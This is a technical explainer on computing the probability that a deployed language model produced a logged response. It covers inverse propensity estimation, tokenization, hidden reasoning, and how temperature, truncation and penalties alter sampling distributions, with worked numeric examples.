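# Computing response propensities from token log-probabilities under truncated sampling

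## What a response propensity is and what depends on it

A response propensity is the probability that a deployed language model, given a prompt, would produce the response that was logged. Language models generate text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, and the software around them usually picks each token at random according to a set of probabilities. The same prompt can therefore lead to a great many different responses, each usually with a minute probability.

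Developers need response propensities when they want to use old conversations to evaluate a new model. A chatbot's logs hold the prompt, the response and often some feedback, such as a thumbs-up, an annotator's grade or a note of whether the suggested code ran. A developer can use these logs to estimate what feedback a new model would have earned from the same users. This avoids two drawbacks of the obvious alternative, an A/B test that sends part of the live traffic to the new model. Agarwal, Basu and colleagues (2017), in *Effective Evaluation Using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers*, point out that a bad candidate harms users for as long as the test runs, and that traffic limits how many candidates can be tested.

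The logs, though, record users' reactions only to the responses they saw, not to others the old model could have given, which is called bandit feedback. They also contain mostly responses that the old model was likely to give. Propensities correct this imbalance by giving less weight to responses that the old model gives more often than the new one does, and more weight to those it gives less often.

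The *serving policy*, μ, is the deployed model together with all its sampling settings, viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The *target policy*, π, is the model and settings whose performance the developer wants to estimate. Both definitions include the settings because some of them, especially temperature and truncation, change the probabilities the software samples from. "Policy" comes from reinforcement learning, where it means a rule that assigns probabilities to actions; here the action is a whole response. Many papers call μ the "logging policy" or "behaviour policy".

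### From logits to the probability of a response

At each step the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p(v) = exp(zᵥ) / Σᵤ exp(zᵤ)

Here zᵥ is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With three tokens whose logits are 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. These add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

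Software mostly works with log-probabilities, the natural logarithms of probabilities, which are measured in nats. A probability of 1 is 0 nats, and a probability of 0.5 is about −0.69 nats. Lowering the log-probability by 1 nat divides the probability by e, or about 2.72.

A response y consists of L tokens. To produce it, the software has to draw y₁ after the prompt x, then y₂ after the prompt and y₁, and so on to the end. The probability of the whole is the product of the probabilities of the steps, and its logarithm is their sum:

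μ(y | x) = μ(y₁ | x) × μ(y₂ | x, y₁) × μ(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

ln μ(y | x) = Σₜ ln μ(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), for t from 1 to L

The propensity of a response is exactly the product of its token probabilities, because each probability is conditioned on all the tokens before it. A three-token response whose steps have probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has a propensity of 0.36. In logarithms, −0.105 − 0.693 − 0.223 ≈ −1.022 nats, and exp(−1.022) ≈ 0.36. The formula uses probabilities from μ, the distribution the software sampled from, which equals the softmax output p only when no setting has altered p.

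### The inverse propensity estimator

Let V(π) be the average feedback the target policy would earn. Each of the n log records gets an *importance weight*, the target policy's probability of the response divided by the serving policy's. The inverse propensity estimator is the average of weight times feedback:

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ, where wᵢ = π(yᵢ | xᵢ) / μ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

It is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over repeated samples of logs. For a single prompt x, with r(x, y) as the average feedback on response y, the proof takes two lines:

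E[w r] = Σ μ(y | x) × [π(y | x) / μ(y | x)] × r(x, y), summing over the responses μ can give

= Σ π(y | x) × r(x, y), which is the target policy's value on that prompt

μ cancels only if the recorded propensity is the true one. The second line also requires the sum to cover every response the target policy might produce. Agarwal and colleagues state this as a support condition, which requires the serving policy to have a positive probability wherever the target policy has one and the feedback is not zero. A response that the serving policy can never produce is missing from the logs, and reweighting the other records cannot recover its feedback.

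Suppose a prompt has two possible answers. The serving policy gives answer A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. The target policy gives each with probability 0.5. Only A earns a reward, of 1, so the target policy's true value is 0.5. The unweighted average reward in the logs is 0.8, which is too high because A is over-represented. Weighting corrects this. A's weight is 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 and A appears in 80% of the records, so the average weighted reward is 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5.

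If the log gives A's propensity as 0.7, the weight becomes 0.5 / 0.7, about 0.714, and the estimate converges to 0.8 × 0.714, or about 0.57. Adding more records doesn't correct the error. This mistake is easy to make, because a temperature of about 0.61 turns a model probability of 0.7 into a sampling probability of 0.8. A log that records the model probability therefore contains this error.

Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, derived a general formula for the bias when the target policy always chooses a single action. The bias is the average of the action's true reward times 1 − p/p̂, where p is the true propensity and p̂ the recorded one (their p is unrelated to the softmax output). In the example, the same algebra gives a factor of 1 − 0.8/0.7 = −0.143. Multiplying this by the true value of 0.5 gives an error of 0.07 in size, the gap between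 0.50 and 0.57.

Wrong propensities can also reverse a comparison. Suppose the serving policy still chooses A and B with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, the log records 0.7 and 0.3, and A now earns 0.6 on average while B earns 0.8. Always answering B is then the better policy. But the estimator gives it a value of 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.3, about 0.53, and gives always answering A a value of 0.6 × 0.8 / 0.7, about 0.69. It therefore ranks the worse policy higher, and the error can't be detected from the two estimates alone.

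Even with exact propensities, an estimate can be unusable because the weights can vary widely. Agarwal and colleagues show this with two inputs, two outputs, and one log record from each of two old policies. One old policy resembles the target, while the other swaps the target's probabilities for the two outputs. The variance of the estimate is 64.27 with both records and 4.27 without the record from the swapped policy.

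The propensity was easy to get right in the systems for which researchers developed these methods. Agarwal and colleagues assume that the system logs it with the input, the output and the feedback. They call it a very mild assumption that the operator can also compute it afterwards, since the operator wrote the policy. *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* (2026) describes a system that still works this way. To choose artwork and video previews, Netflix sends a small share of its traffic to a policy that picks among candidates at random from a known distribution, and it logs the exact probability of each pick as it serves it. A chatbot's operator also controls the policy, but the propensity of a chatbot response is a product of hundreds or thousands of factors, each of which depends on the sampling settings and on the software that computed it.

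### Who uses response likelihoods, and who avoids them

Some training methods rely on the same ratio. A reward model learns to score responses from human comparisons, which people usually made on the output of an early version of the model being trained. As training continues, those comparisons fit the model's current output less well. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes weighting each comparison by the ratio of the current policy's probabilities to the original policy's, which requires no new labels. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a product of per-token ratios to fine-tuning on text from another model. According to *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026), standard practice in reinforcement learning is to correct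 token by token instead of using the full product, an approximation that improves stability.

*Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (Bhargava, Jain and colleagues, 2024) gave an early formulation for evaluation. A logging policy produces a ranked list of responses, a person re-ranks it, and the goal is to estimate how often another model's top response would match the person's favourite. The paper proves that the inverse propensity estimator is unbiased in this setting and tests it on 500 prompts with seven responses each. Two open models, Phi-3 and Llama 3, were used to compute the probabilities, with Phi-3 treated as the logging policy. The plain estimator did worst at every list length. The test differs from a deployed chatbot in two ways. Other models had written the responses, and the method rescales the probabilities to add up to one over the seven candidates, whereas a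 real serving policy spreads its probability over a vast number of texts.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested a setting closer to real use, with discouraging results. They logged responses from Llama 3.3 70B to 4,961 prompts and obtained propensities by re-scoring, which means running a model over the finished text to read off its token log-probabilities. One target policy was a clone, the same model with the same prompt but a different random seed, so its true weights are all 1. The computed weights varied so much that the *effective sample size* was only 26% of the number of logged responses. It would be 100% if all the weights were equal, as they should be for a clone, so the loss comes from errors in the propensities. When ranking all five policies, a version of the estimator with stabilised weights put 47% of pairs in the right order, slightly worse than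 chance. Generating fresh responses and grading them with a calibrated AI judge got 94% right. Landesberg and Narayan blame both bad propensities and a shortage of logged responses resembling what the target policies would write, but they could not cleanly separate the two.

In *OTROPE*, Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026) propose a method of the same name that doesn't use likelihoods. They give two reasons for avoiding them. First, many models are available only through closed APIs, which often return no usable probabilities. Landesberg and Narayan likewise found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not offer re-scoring of a given text for their chat models. Second, small differences per token add up over a long response until nearly all the weights are close to zero and a few are enormous. Two models that differ by a steady 0.02 nats per token are 6 nats apart after 300 tokens, a factor of about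 400 in probability.

OTROPE instead converts each prompt and response into a vector that represents its meaning, then reweights the old, human-graded responses so that their vectors match those of fresh responses from the target model. With GPT-4 as the target on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models, its average error in estimating the win rate was 0.049, against 0.414 for importance weighting. Token probabilities were unavailable in this test, so Xiang and colleagues used a classifier to estimate the importance weights. The gap is therefore weak evidence about how importance weighting would perform with properly computed propensities.

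Others redefine the action so that its probability is easier to handle. In *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data*, Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues (2025) evaluate the choice of prompt, keep the text-generating model fixed, and pool feedback across similar sentences. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) covers only a chatbot's choice of tool and style. In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) study agents that act over many turns. They simulate the environment's replies to the new agent, partly because the logs may come from an unknown mixture of models.

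Response propensities cannot remove the bias that can arise when users pick their own model. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, stress that people who choose a model may also be inclined to rate it well. The propensity accounts for how the model samples a response but not for the user's choice of model. Jin and Syrgkanis replay the candidate models on stored prompts and take unbiased ratings from a small randomised experiment.

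Each of these alternatives requires fresh responses, a randomised experiment or an assumption that similar texts earn similar feedback. Landesberg and Narayan think reweighting logs can still be useful when responses are short or the target policy is nearly identical to the serving policy. In the second case, the true weights are all close to 1, so even a modest error in the propensities can be larger than the difference the developer wants to measure.

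## Deciding which event the probability refers to

A propensity can be wrong because it was computed for the wrong event. "The response" can mean the sequence of tokens that the model sampled, the text that those tokens spell, or what appeared on the user's screen after the software removed hidden reasoning and applied any filters. These can have very different probabilities, because several token sequences can spell the same text and several texts can leave the same words on the screen.

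For reweighting logs, the token sequence is usually the best choice of event. Its probability is a single product, while the other two require a sum over every sequence the model could have sampled with the same result. The inverse propensity estimator stays unbiased when token sequences are treated as the responses, because the tokens determine what the user sees and therefore the average feedback. But the developer needs to have logged the sequence and to use the same event in the numerator and denominator of the importance weight.

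### How the response ended

A model ends its response by sampling a special end token, so the response's propensity includes the probability of that token as a factor. Suppose a model starts with "Yes" with probability 0.6 and then samples the end token with probability 0.5. The one-word response "Yes" then has a propensity of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, while 0.6 is the total probability of all responses that start with "Yes", including "Yes, but only on Sundays".

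A response cut off by the length limit has no end factor, because the software stopped it. If the limit in the example were one token, the response "Yes" would have a propensity of 0.6. The same word has a different propensity when the model ends the response itself, so the log has to record why generation stopped. Both policies also need the same limit, because a target policy with a longer one would have continued the response, and feedback on a fragment is poor evidence about the finished text. The cut can even fall inside a character that takes several bytes to store. Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, found three such responses. The broken character became a replacement symbol in the text, so the bytes the model had produced could no longer be identified from the text alone.

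The token that ends a response depends on the model. LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026) describes two cases from Miles, a framework for training agents. Qwen3 stops by sampling a marker that closes its turn, and the marker's probability is a factor in the propensity. The chat template, a fixed pattern that turns a list of messages into one string, then adds a line break, which contributes no factor because the model never sampled it. GLM-4.7 stops by sampling the marker that opens the next message, and it has different markers for users and tools. If the sampled marker doesn't match the source of the next message, Miles overwrites it and excludes that position from training. The propensity calculation still requires the probability of the marker that the model sampled.

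An operator can also set a stop string, a piece of text at which the serving engine (the software that runs the model for users) halts and which it usually deletes from the output. Suppose the stop string is a line break, and the vocabulary has one token for a single line break and another for two. The model writes "Paris" with probability 0.8, then samples the single break with probability 0.5 or the double break with probability 0.2. The two token sequences have probabilities 0.40 and 0.16, and the user sees "Paris" either way. If nothing else could have ended the response there, the visible text has probability 0.56. Someone reading a log that holds only "Paris" can't tell which sequence occurred.

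### Tokens the model did not choose

Some tokens in a response come from the template or the operator, such as an opening bracket that the operator forces at the start of every answer. Each contributes a factor of one, because the serving policy puts it there with certainty. Multiplying in the model's own probability for the bracket would make the propensity too low. The target policy's factor is also one if it forces the same token. If it leaves the choice to the model, the model's probability belongs in the numerator. (A grammar mask, which forbids some tokens but leaves a choice among the rest, does not in general give a factor of one.)

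Messages from users and tools have probabilities too, but these cancel. Liu and colleagues show this for agents by writing an interaction as alternating steps of the model and its environment. With m₁ and m₂ as the model's messages, o as the reply between them, and h₁ and h₂ as the history before each message, the serving policy's probability of the exchange is

μ(m₁ | h₁) × P(o | h₁, m₁) × μ(m₂ | h₂)

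The target policy's probability has the same middle term, so the importance weight is

[π(m₁ | h₁) / μ(m₁ | h₁)] × [π(m₂ | h₂) / μ(m₂ | h₂)]

The cancellation requires the user or tool to reply the same way to the same messages from either model. For example, it fails if the target policy runs with a different search tool.

Training systems already distinguish the tokens a model generates from those it is given. NVIDIA's *On-Policy Corrections* treats user messages and tool responses as independent of the model, and reasoning, chat text and tool calls as the model's output. The system in *Polar* (2026) copies the sampled tokens from the engine's response and uses a mask to restrict training to them. The same mask can select which token probabilities to multiply when computing a propensity.

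### One text, many token sequences

A tokenizer splits a given text in one standard way, the canonical tokenization, but the model can sample other splits. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, illustrate this with a vocabulary of a, ab, b, c, ca and cab, which allows four ways to write "cab". With made-up probabilities, and leaving out the end token, they might look like this:

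| Tokens sampled | Probability |
|---|---|
| cab | 0.20 |
| ca, b | 0.04 × 0.50 = 0.020 |
| c, ab | 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005 |
| c, a, b | 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.005 |

The total probability of the text "cab" is 0.23. The number of splits grows exponentially with the length of the text. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) proves that computing the total is #P-hard, so an efficient exact method probably doesn't exist.

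The canonical split of a string into tokens usually has most of the string's probability. Pohl, Cognetta and colleagues (2025) found this for Llama 2 and Gemma 3 in *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization*. Much of the remaining probability was on splits that differed from the canonical one only by dividing one token in two. Adding the probabilities of any set of distinct splits gives a lower bound on the string's total probability. Importance sampling, the usual way to approximate that total, often gave estimates that were far too low.

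Chirkova and colleagues measured how much probability the other tokenizations of a text add, using two older models, GPT-2 and BLOOM. The gap was usually below 0.5% of the log-likelihood and reached about 2% for transcribed speech. A propensity depends on the absolute gap, which can be large even when the percentage is small. For GPT-2 on Wikipedia, the gap was 0.005 bits per character, or 5 bits over 1,000 characters, which is a factor of 32 in probability. For BLOOM on French text of the same length, the factor would be about 1.7.

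These figures are for text that people wrote, often with long and rare words. The other splits matter much less for a model's own output. In their audit, Dong and Qin sampled 2,048 responses of at most 200 tokens for each of twelve combinations of model and task, then converted each response to text and back to tokens. In ten combinations, at most 0.39% of responses came back with different tokens. The rates were 4.1% and 5.2% in the other two, which both used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on school mathematics problems. In every combination, at most 0.08% of all sampled tokens changed.

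A response makes that round trip from tokens to text and back when a service stores only the text and a developer re-scores it later. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* gives the example of a model that samples "HAVING" as H and AVING, which the tokenizer later splits into HAV and ING. In the table above, sampling ca and then b has a propensity of 0.02. Re-tokenizing the stored text gives the single token cab and a computed propensity of 0.20, which is ten times too high.

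The effect on an estimate depends on how the two policies spread their probability over the splits. Let k_μ(s) be the share of text s's probability that the serving policy puts on the canonical split, and k_π(s) the same share for the target policy. If the developer scores only canonical splits, the estimator's average for a prompt is

Σ μ(s) × [π(s) k_π(s) / (μ(s) k_μ(s))] × r(s) = Σ π(s) × r(s) × [k_π(s) / k_μ(s)], summing over texts

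The bias disappears if the shares are equal. In the example, k_μ is 0.20 / 0.23, or 0.87, so a target policy with a share of 0.95 would get about 9% too much credit for "cab". Dong and Qin's audit also gives the average of k_μ, because that average is the probability of sampling a canonical sequence. The average was above 99.6% in the ten ordinary cases. On short responses the average bias should therefore be small, though individual weights can still be badly wrong.

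Even related models can split the same text into tokens differently. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment that replaced some of a base model's tokens with those chosen by a version trained further with reinforcement learning. Of 9,472 replacements, 373 changed only how the text was split.

Stored text can also differ from what the model wrote, and re-scoring it then gives the probability of a different string. Engines often parse a tool call into a structured object and later turn it back into text. In an example from LMSYS, this adds a space after every comma and colon, and the vLLM project warns that some parsers silently correct invalid code. The round trip changed the text in all nine test cases that Dong and Qin constructed.

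If the token ids (the numbers that identify the sampled tokens) are saved, the event is the exact sequence that the model sampled, and its probability needs no sum over alternatives. Since version 0.10.2, the vLLM engine can return the ids through its `return_token_ids` setting. The training system in *ProRL Agent* (2026) passes them unchanged from generation to training, along with their log-probabilities. According to Microsoft's documentation for its Agent Lightning framework, OpenAI's public API returns log-probabilities but not token ids.

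The log should also hold the prompt's token ids. In a long conversation, the prompt contains the model's own earlier messages, which the engine may have re-tokenized. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Agent Lightning v1.0* that some training frameworks replace the re-tokenized messages with the originally sampled tokens. This makes the history continuous, but the model never received that prompt, and its next response would have had a different probability under it.

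### Hidden reasoning

Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and the service hides it from the user. If c is the reasoning and y the visible answer, the probability of the answer is a sum over every chain that could have led to it:

μ(y | x) = Σ μ(c | x) × μ(y | x, c), summing over chains c

Suppose a model follows chain A with probability 0.6 and then answers "12" with probability 0.9. Otherwise it follows chain B and answers "12" with probability 0.3. The *marginal* probability of the answer is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66. If the log contains chain A, the *joint* probability of the reasoning and the answer is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Scoring only the answer tokens that follow chain A gives 0.9, the *conditional* probability of the answer given that chain, which leaves out the probability of the chain itself.

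The marginal probability is out of reach for real models, which have far too many possible chains. A developer who logged the reasoning doesn't need it. With the joint probabilities in the weight, w = π(c, y | x) / μ(c, y | x), μ cancels as it does for whole responses, and the estimator's average is

E[w r] = Σ r(x, y) × [Σ π(c, y | x) over chains], summing over answers

= Σ π(y | x) × r(x, y)

This is the target policy's value on the prompt. The proof needs a stronger support condition than before, namely that the serving policy can produce every pair of chain and answer that the target policy can. But the proof still holds when the feedback depends on the reasoning, as it may if the service shows users a summary of that reasoning, whereas marginal weights can then be biased.

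Joint weights also vary more. Among records with the same answer, a chain c appears with probability μ(c, y | x) / μ(y | x). Averaging the joint weight over those chains gives π(y | x) / μ(y | x), which is the marginal weight. The joint weight is thus the marginal weight plus noise. If the feedback depends only on the answer, the extra variance is

Var(w_joint r) − Var(w_marginal r) = E[r² × Var(w_joint | y)]

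and this is never negative. In the example, let the target policy follow chain A with probability 0.2 and chain B with probability 0.8, and answer as before once it has its chain. Its marginal probability of "12" is 0.42, so the marginal weight is 0.42 / 0.66 = 0.64. The joint weight is 0.33 for chain A and 2 for chain B. These average 0.64 as well, because 82% of the records with this answer contain chain A. Real chains can run to thousands of tokens. Two models that always agree on the answer but word their reasoning differently would have marginal weights of 1 and wildly scattered joint weights.

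If the service did not log the reasoning, the developer can only estimate the marginal probability, for example by sampling new chains from the deployed model and averaging the probability of the logged answer over them. The average is unbiased, but the importance weight divides by it, and the reciprocal of a noisy estimate is too large on average. With one new chain in the example, the reciprocal averages 0.6 / 0.9 + 0.4 / 0.3 = 2.0, while the correct value is 1 / 0.66 = 1.52. More chains reduce the bias. But for a long answer, nearly every new chain may give the logged wording a tiny probability, so the estimate depends on rare chains that the sample will probably miss. The method also fails once the operator has retired the model. Scoring the answer directly after the prompt is not a substitute, because it gives the probability of the answer without reasoning.

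Reasoning can also be missing from a log that seems complete. LMSYS reports that the default templates of Qwen3 and Kimi K2 remove all reasoning from before the latest user message when they build the next prompt. A developer who saves only the final prompt therefore loses the earlier reasoning. Restoring all of it and scoring the conversation as one text would also be wrong, because the model generated its later answers without the earlier reasoning in its prompt. Each call needs its own record of prompt, reasoning and answer.

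### Choosing, filtering and mapping outputs

Some services draw several drafts and show the one that a scoring model likes best. The propensity of the displayed response then depends on the drafts it had to beat. Let n be the number of drafts and q the probability that a single draft scores lower than y. If no other response ties with y, then

P(y is shown) = (q + μ(y | x))ⁿ − qⁿ

This is the probability that no draft scores above y, minus the probability that every draft scores below it. If a model gives answer A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and the scorer prefers B, then with two drafts the user sees B with probability 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. For a long response, which has a very small probability, the formula is close to n × qⁿ⁻¹ × μ(y | x). With four drafts, the best possible response is therefore about four times as likely to appear as it is under μ alone, and a response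 of median quality is about half as likely.

The developer can estimate q by scoring fresh drafts. If the service logged all n drafts, the product of their ratios π/μ is an exact weight for a target policy that uses the same number of drafts and the same scorer. Each extra draft adds variance, as hidden reasoning does.

Filters change propensities in a similar way. Let b be the probability that a filter blocks a draft for a given prompt. If the service redraws until a draft passes, a permitted response has a propensity of μ(y | x) / (1 − b). If the service shows a fixed refusal message instead, that message has a probability of at least b, since it replaces every blocked draft. These corrections do not generally cancel in the importance weight, because the filter may block the two policies' drafts at different rates. If the service shows the fixed message but logs the blocked draft, the developer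 can avoid the correction by weighting by the draft's own probability.

Agents often need one more step, which maps free text to an action that the environment allows. Liu and colleagues give the probability of the executed action a as a sum over raw outputs u:

π(a | h) = Σ π(u | h) × Γ(a | h, u), summing over raw outputs u

Γ is the probability that the software maps the output u to the action a. In one reported case from ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, the model wrote "go to garbagecan 1." while it was already there, so the command was not among the 29 the game allowed. The software looked for the allowed command that shared the most words with the output. Two commands tied with two words each, and the software executed the one listed first, "go to cabinet 1". The propensity of that action includes the probability of every malformed output that the same rule would map to it,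 and nobody can list all of those outputs.

Liu and colleagues therefore used a proxy when they tested importance weighting against their own method. They computed the token likelihood of the executed action's text under each model, as if the model had written it. They had also logged the raw outputs, and if both policies use the same mapping, Γ cancels and the developer can weight by the raw output's probability, by the same argument as for hidden reasoning. But this would not have worked on their data, because they had collected it with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. The serving policy had only one possible output per prompt, so the support condition failed for anything else the target policy might write. Plain importance sampling ranked the policies badly, with an average rank correlation of −0.61 with their true values. The proxy and the missing support could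 each have contributed to that, so the result is weak evidence against weighting with exact propensities.

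## Rebuilding the distribution each token was drawn from

Each factor in a response's propensity is a token's probability under the distribution the engine drew it from, which usually isn't the model's own softmax output. Before drawing a token, an engine can raise or lower the scores of particular tokens, forbid others, sharpen or flatten the whole distribution, and discard its unlikely tail. To get the right factor, a developer has to repeat these operations on the same logits, with the same settings and in the same order.

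### Changing the scores of particular tokens

The simplest operation is a *logit bias*, a number bᵥ that the operator adds to a token's logit:

z′ᵥ = zᵥ + bᵥ

Adding a bias of 1 to a token's logit multiplies its probability by e, or about 2.72, relative to any token without a bias. If the engine then divides the logits by a temperature of 0.7, the factor grows to exp(1/0.7), or about 4.17.

Frequency and presence penalties discourage repetition by subtracting from the logits of tokens that have already appeared. If token v has appeared cᵥ times, then

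z′ᵥ = zᵥ − f × cᵥ − g × [cᵥ > 0]

The frequency penalty f grows each time the token appears. The presence penalty g applies only once, because the bracket equals 1 if the token has appeared at all and 0 otherwise. In SGLang, another serving engine, both can range from −2 to 2, and negative values encourage repetition (SGLang, *Sampling Parameters*).

The repetition penalty θ rescales the logit of a token that has appeared:

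z′ᵥ = zᵥ / θ if zᵥ is positive, and zᵥ × θ otherwise

Because the rule treats positive and negative logits separately, a θ above 1 never raises a logit. But the result depends on where zero lies on the logit scale, which is arbitrary because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged (Aboulalaâ, 2026, *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*). A developer who has stored only log-probabilities therefore can't reproduce a repetition penalty exactly. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the first token a probability of 0.67. A penalty of 2 on that token lowers its logit to 1 and its probability to 0.42. Applying the same penalty to its log-probability instead doubles −0.41 to −0.82, which gives a probability of 0.57 after rescaling.

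Implementations also differ in which tokens they count as repeats and how heavily they penalize them. vLLM passes the prompt's tokens to its penalty function along with the response's. By default, llama.cpp looks back over only the last 64 tokens, according to the manual page for Debian's *llama-server*. In the sampling code of an audio model on Hugging Face, the penalty compounds, so a positive logit is divided by θ² if its token appears twice in the window.

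A *mask* forbids tokens by setting their logits to minus infinity, which makes their probabilities zero. Operators use masks to ban words, to restrict a response to a list of allowed tokens, or to make it follow a grammar such as JSON's. A mask can also enforce a minimum length by forbidding the end token. Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation* describes two settings for this in the Transformers library: `min_length`, which counts the prompt, and `min_new_tokens`, which does not. With a 90-token prompt and a minimum of 100, `min_length` forbids the end token for 10 steps and `min_new_tokens` forbids it for 100.

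Some masks depend on the text so far. The Transformers library can forbid any token that would complete a repeated phrase of n tokens, including phrases from the prompt. Hugging Face warns that banning repeated two-token phrases could limit an article about New York to one mention of the city's name. Each factor in the propensity is already conditional on the earlier tokens, so the developer only has to recompute the mask and the penalties at every step.

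### Temperature and truncation

Temperature T divides every logit before the softmax:

p_T(v) = exp(z′ᵥ / T) / Σᵤ exp(z′ᵤ / T)

If no earlier step has changed the logits, this is the same as raising each of the model's probabilities to the power 1/T and rescaling them to add up to one. Sebastian Raschka, who writes tutorials on language models, gives an example with T = 0.5, which squares the probabilities. After rescaling, 0.50, 0.25, 0.15, 0.07 and 0.03 become 0.734, 0.183, 0.066, 0.014 and 0.003.

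The sum in the denominator covers the whole vocabulary, so the sampled token's own probability isn't enough to work out the effect of temperature. A token with probability 0.5 rises to 0.734 in this example, but it would stay at 0.5 if the only other token also had probability 0.5.

As T approaches zero, all the probability moves to the most likely token. At T = 0.1, the first of the five tokens already has a probability of 0.999. To avoid dividing by zero, vLLM switches to greedy decoding below a temperature of 0.00001. One response to each prompt then has a propensity of one, and every other response has zero. That response may differ from the unmodified model's greedy response, because vLLM applies masks, biases and penalties before picking the largest logit. If two tokens tie for the largest logit, the mathematical limit gives each of them half the probability. Greedy decoding picks just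 one (Ji, Tutunov et al., 2026, *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex*), and the choice depends on the code's tie-breaking rule.

Even at moderate temperatures, every token that no mask forbids keeps some chance of selection. Truncation removes this chance for unlikely tokens by limiting the draw to a kept set S. The three common rules are:

- Top-k keeps the k tokens with the largest logits.
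- Min-p keeps tokens whose probability is at least a fraction m of the most likely token's. Hugging Face gives 0.01 to 0.2 as the typical range for m.
- Top-p sorts the tokens from most to least likely and keeps the shortest run from the top whose total probability reaches a threshold c.

Top-p keeps the token that crosses the threshold. With the five probabilities above and c = 0.92, the first three tokens add up to 0.90 and the fourth raises the total to 0.97, so top-p keeps the first four. Code that kept only tokens whose running total stays below 0.92 would drop the fourth.

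Definitions differ when the total exactly equals the threshold. Ji and colleagues stop when the total reaches the threshold, while SGLang's documentation says the total must exceed it. With c = 0.90, the first definition keeps three of the five tokens and the second keeps four. Rounding error in the total can change the number kept under either definition.

Ties at the cut-off cause a similar problem. Suppose four tokens have probabilities 0.50, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10, and k is 3. Ji and colleagues keep exactly k tokens and break ties arbitrarily, so the surviving 0.10 token gets a probability of 0.10 / 0.80 = 0.125. An implementation that keeps every token whose logit is at least the third-largest would keep both, at 0.10 / 0.90 = 0.111 each. Ties are more common than one might expect because many models produce logits in 16-bit formats, which represent relatively few distinct values. vLLM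 converts the logits to 32 bits before it samples, but the conversion can't separate values that were already equal.

### The kept-mass correction

After truncation, the engine samples from a softmax over the kept set alone:

μ(v) = exp(z′ᵥ / T) / Σ exp(z′ᵤ / T), summing over u in S

Ji and colleagues write the distribution in this form. Dividing the top and bottom by the same sum over the whole vocabulary turns the numerator into p_T(v) and the denominator into the *kept mass*, K, the total probability of the kept set under p_T. This is how Aboulalaâ writes it:

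μ(v) = p_T(v) / K for tokens in S, and 0 for all others

ln μ(v) = ln p_T(v) − ln K

The processed log-probability is therefore the temperature-adjusted log-probability minus the log of the kept mass K. Since K is at most 1, this correction never lowers the probability of a kept token. The formula holds for any rule that selects which tokens to keep, including a grammar mask if the developer computes p_T from the unmasked logits.

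The correction is small for one token but very large for a whole response. With a kept mass of 0.97, leaving it out makes a token's probability 3% too low, an error of 0.0305 nats. Over 500 such tokens, the error is 15.2 nats, and the computed propensity is about four million times too small. These figures are realistic. Aboulalaâ puts the tail of unlikely tokens at a few percent of the probability and explains why engines truncate with an example of 3% and 500 tokens, in which a model sampled without truncation would almost certainly pick at least one implausible token. The chance of avoiding them all is 0.97⁵⁰⁰, about one in four million, which is the same factor by which the uncorrected propensity is too small.

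If the developer corrects only the target policy, the missing factor makes the importance weight four million times too large. Leaving the correction out of both policies cancels the error only if their kept masses have the same product over the response. If one policy's kept mass averages 0.970 per token and the other's averages 0.968, the weight is still off by a factor of 2.8 after 500 tokens.

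If the engine applies temperature before top-p and uses no other truncation, the kept mass is never below the threshold c, which limits the correction. With c = 0.95, the correction is at most 0.051 nats per token, or 25.6 nats over 500 tokens. The kept mass varies from step to step, depending on where the threshold falls among the sorted tokens, so an average correction won't give the right propensity for an individual response.

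A developer who knows the kept set doesn't need the discarded tokens. Without biases or penalties, the formula becomes

ln μ(v) = (1/T) × ln p(v) − ln Σ p(u)^(1/T), summing over u in S

Under top-k with k = 20, for example, 20 stored log-probabilities per step are enough.

### The order of operations

The kept set can depend on whether the engine truncates before or after it applies temperature. With T = 0.7, temperature changes the same five probabilities to 0.614, 0.228, 0.110, 0.037 and 0.011. The first three add up to 0.952, so top-p with a threshold of 0.92 keeps three tokens. If top-p acts on the original probabilities instead, it keeps four.

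| Model's probability | Temperature first | Truncation first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.645 | 0.621 |
| 0.25 | 0.240 | 0.231 |
| 0.15 | 0.115 | 0.111 |
| 0.07 | 0 | 0.037 |
| 0.03 | 0 | 0 |

The fourth token has a probability of zero in one order and 0.037 in the other. A developer who assumes the wrong order may therefore compute a propensity of zero for a response that a user received.

The kept-mass identity works whether temperature or truncation comes first, but K must be the kept set's total under the temperature-adjusted distribution. When truncation comes first, the four kept tokens total 0.97 in the model's original distribution and 0.989 after temperature, so the correct probability of the first token is 0.614 / 0.989 = 0.621. Dividing by 0.97 would incorrectly give 0.633.

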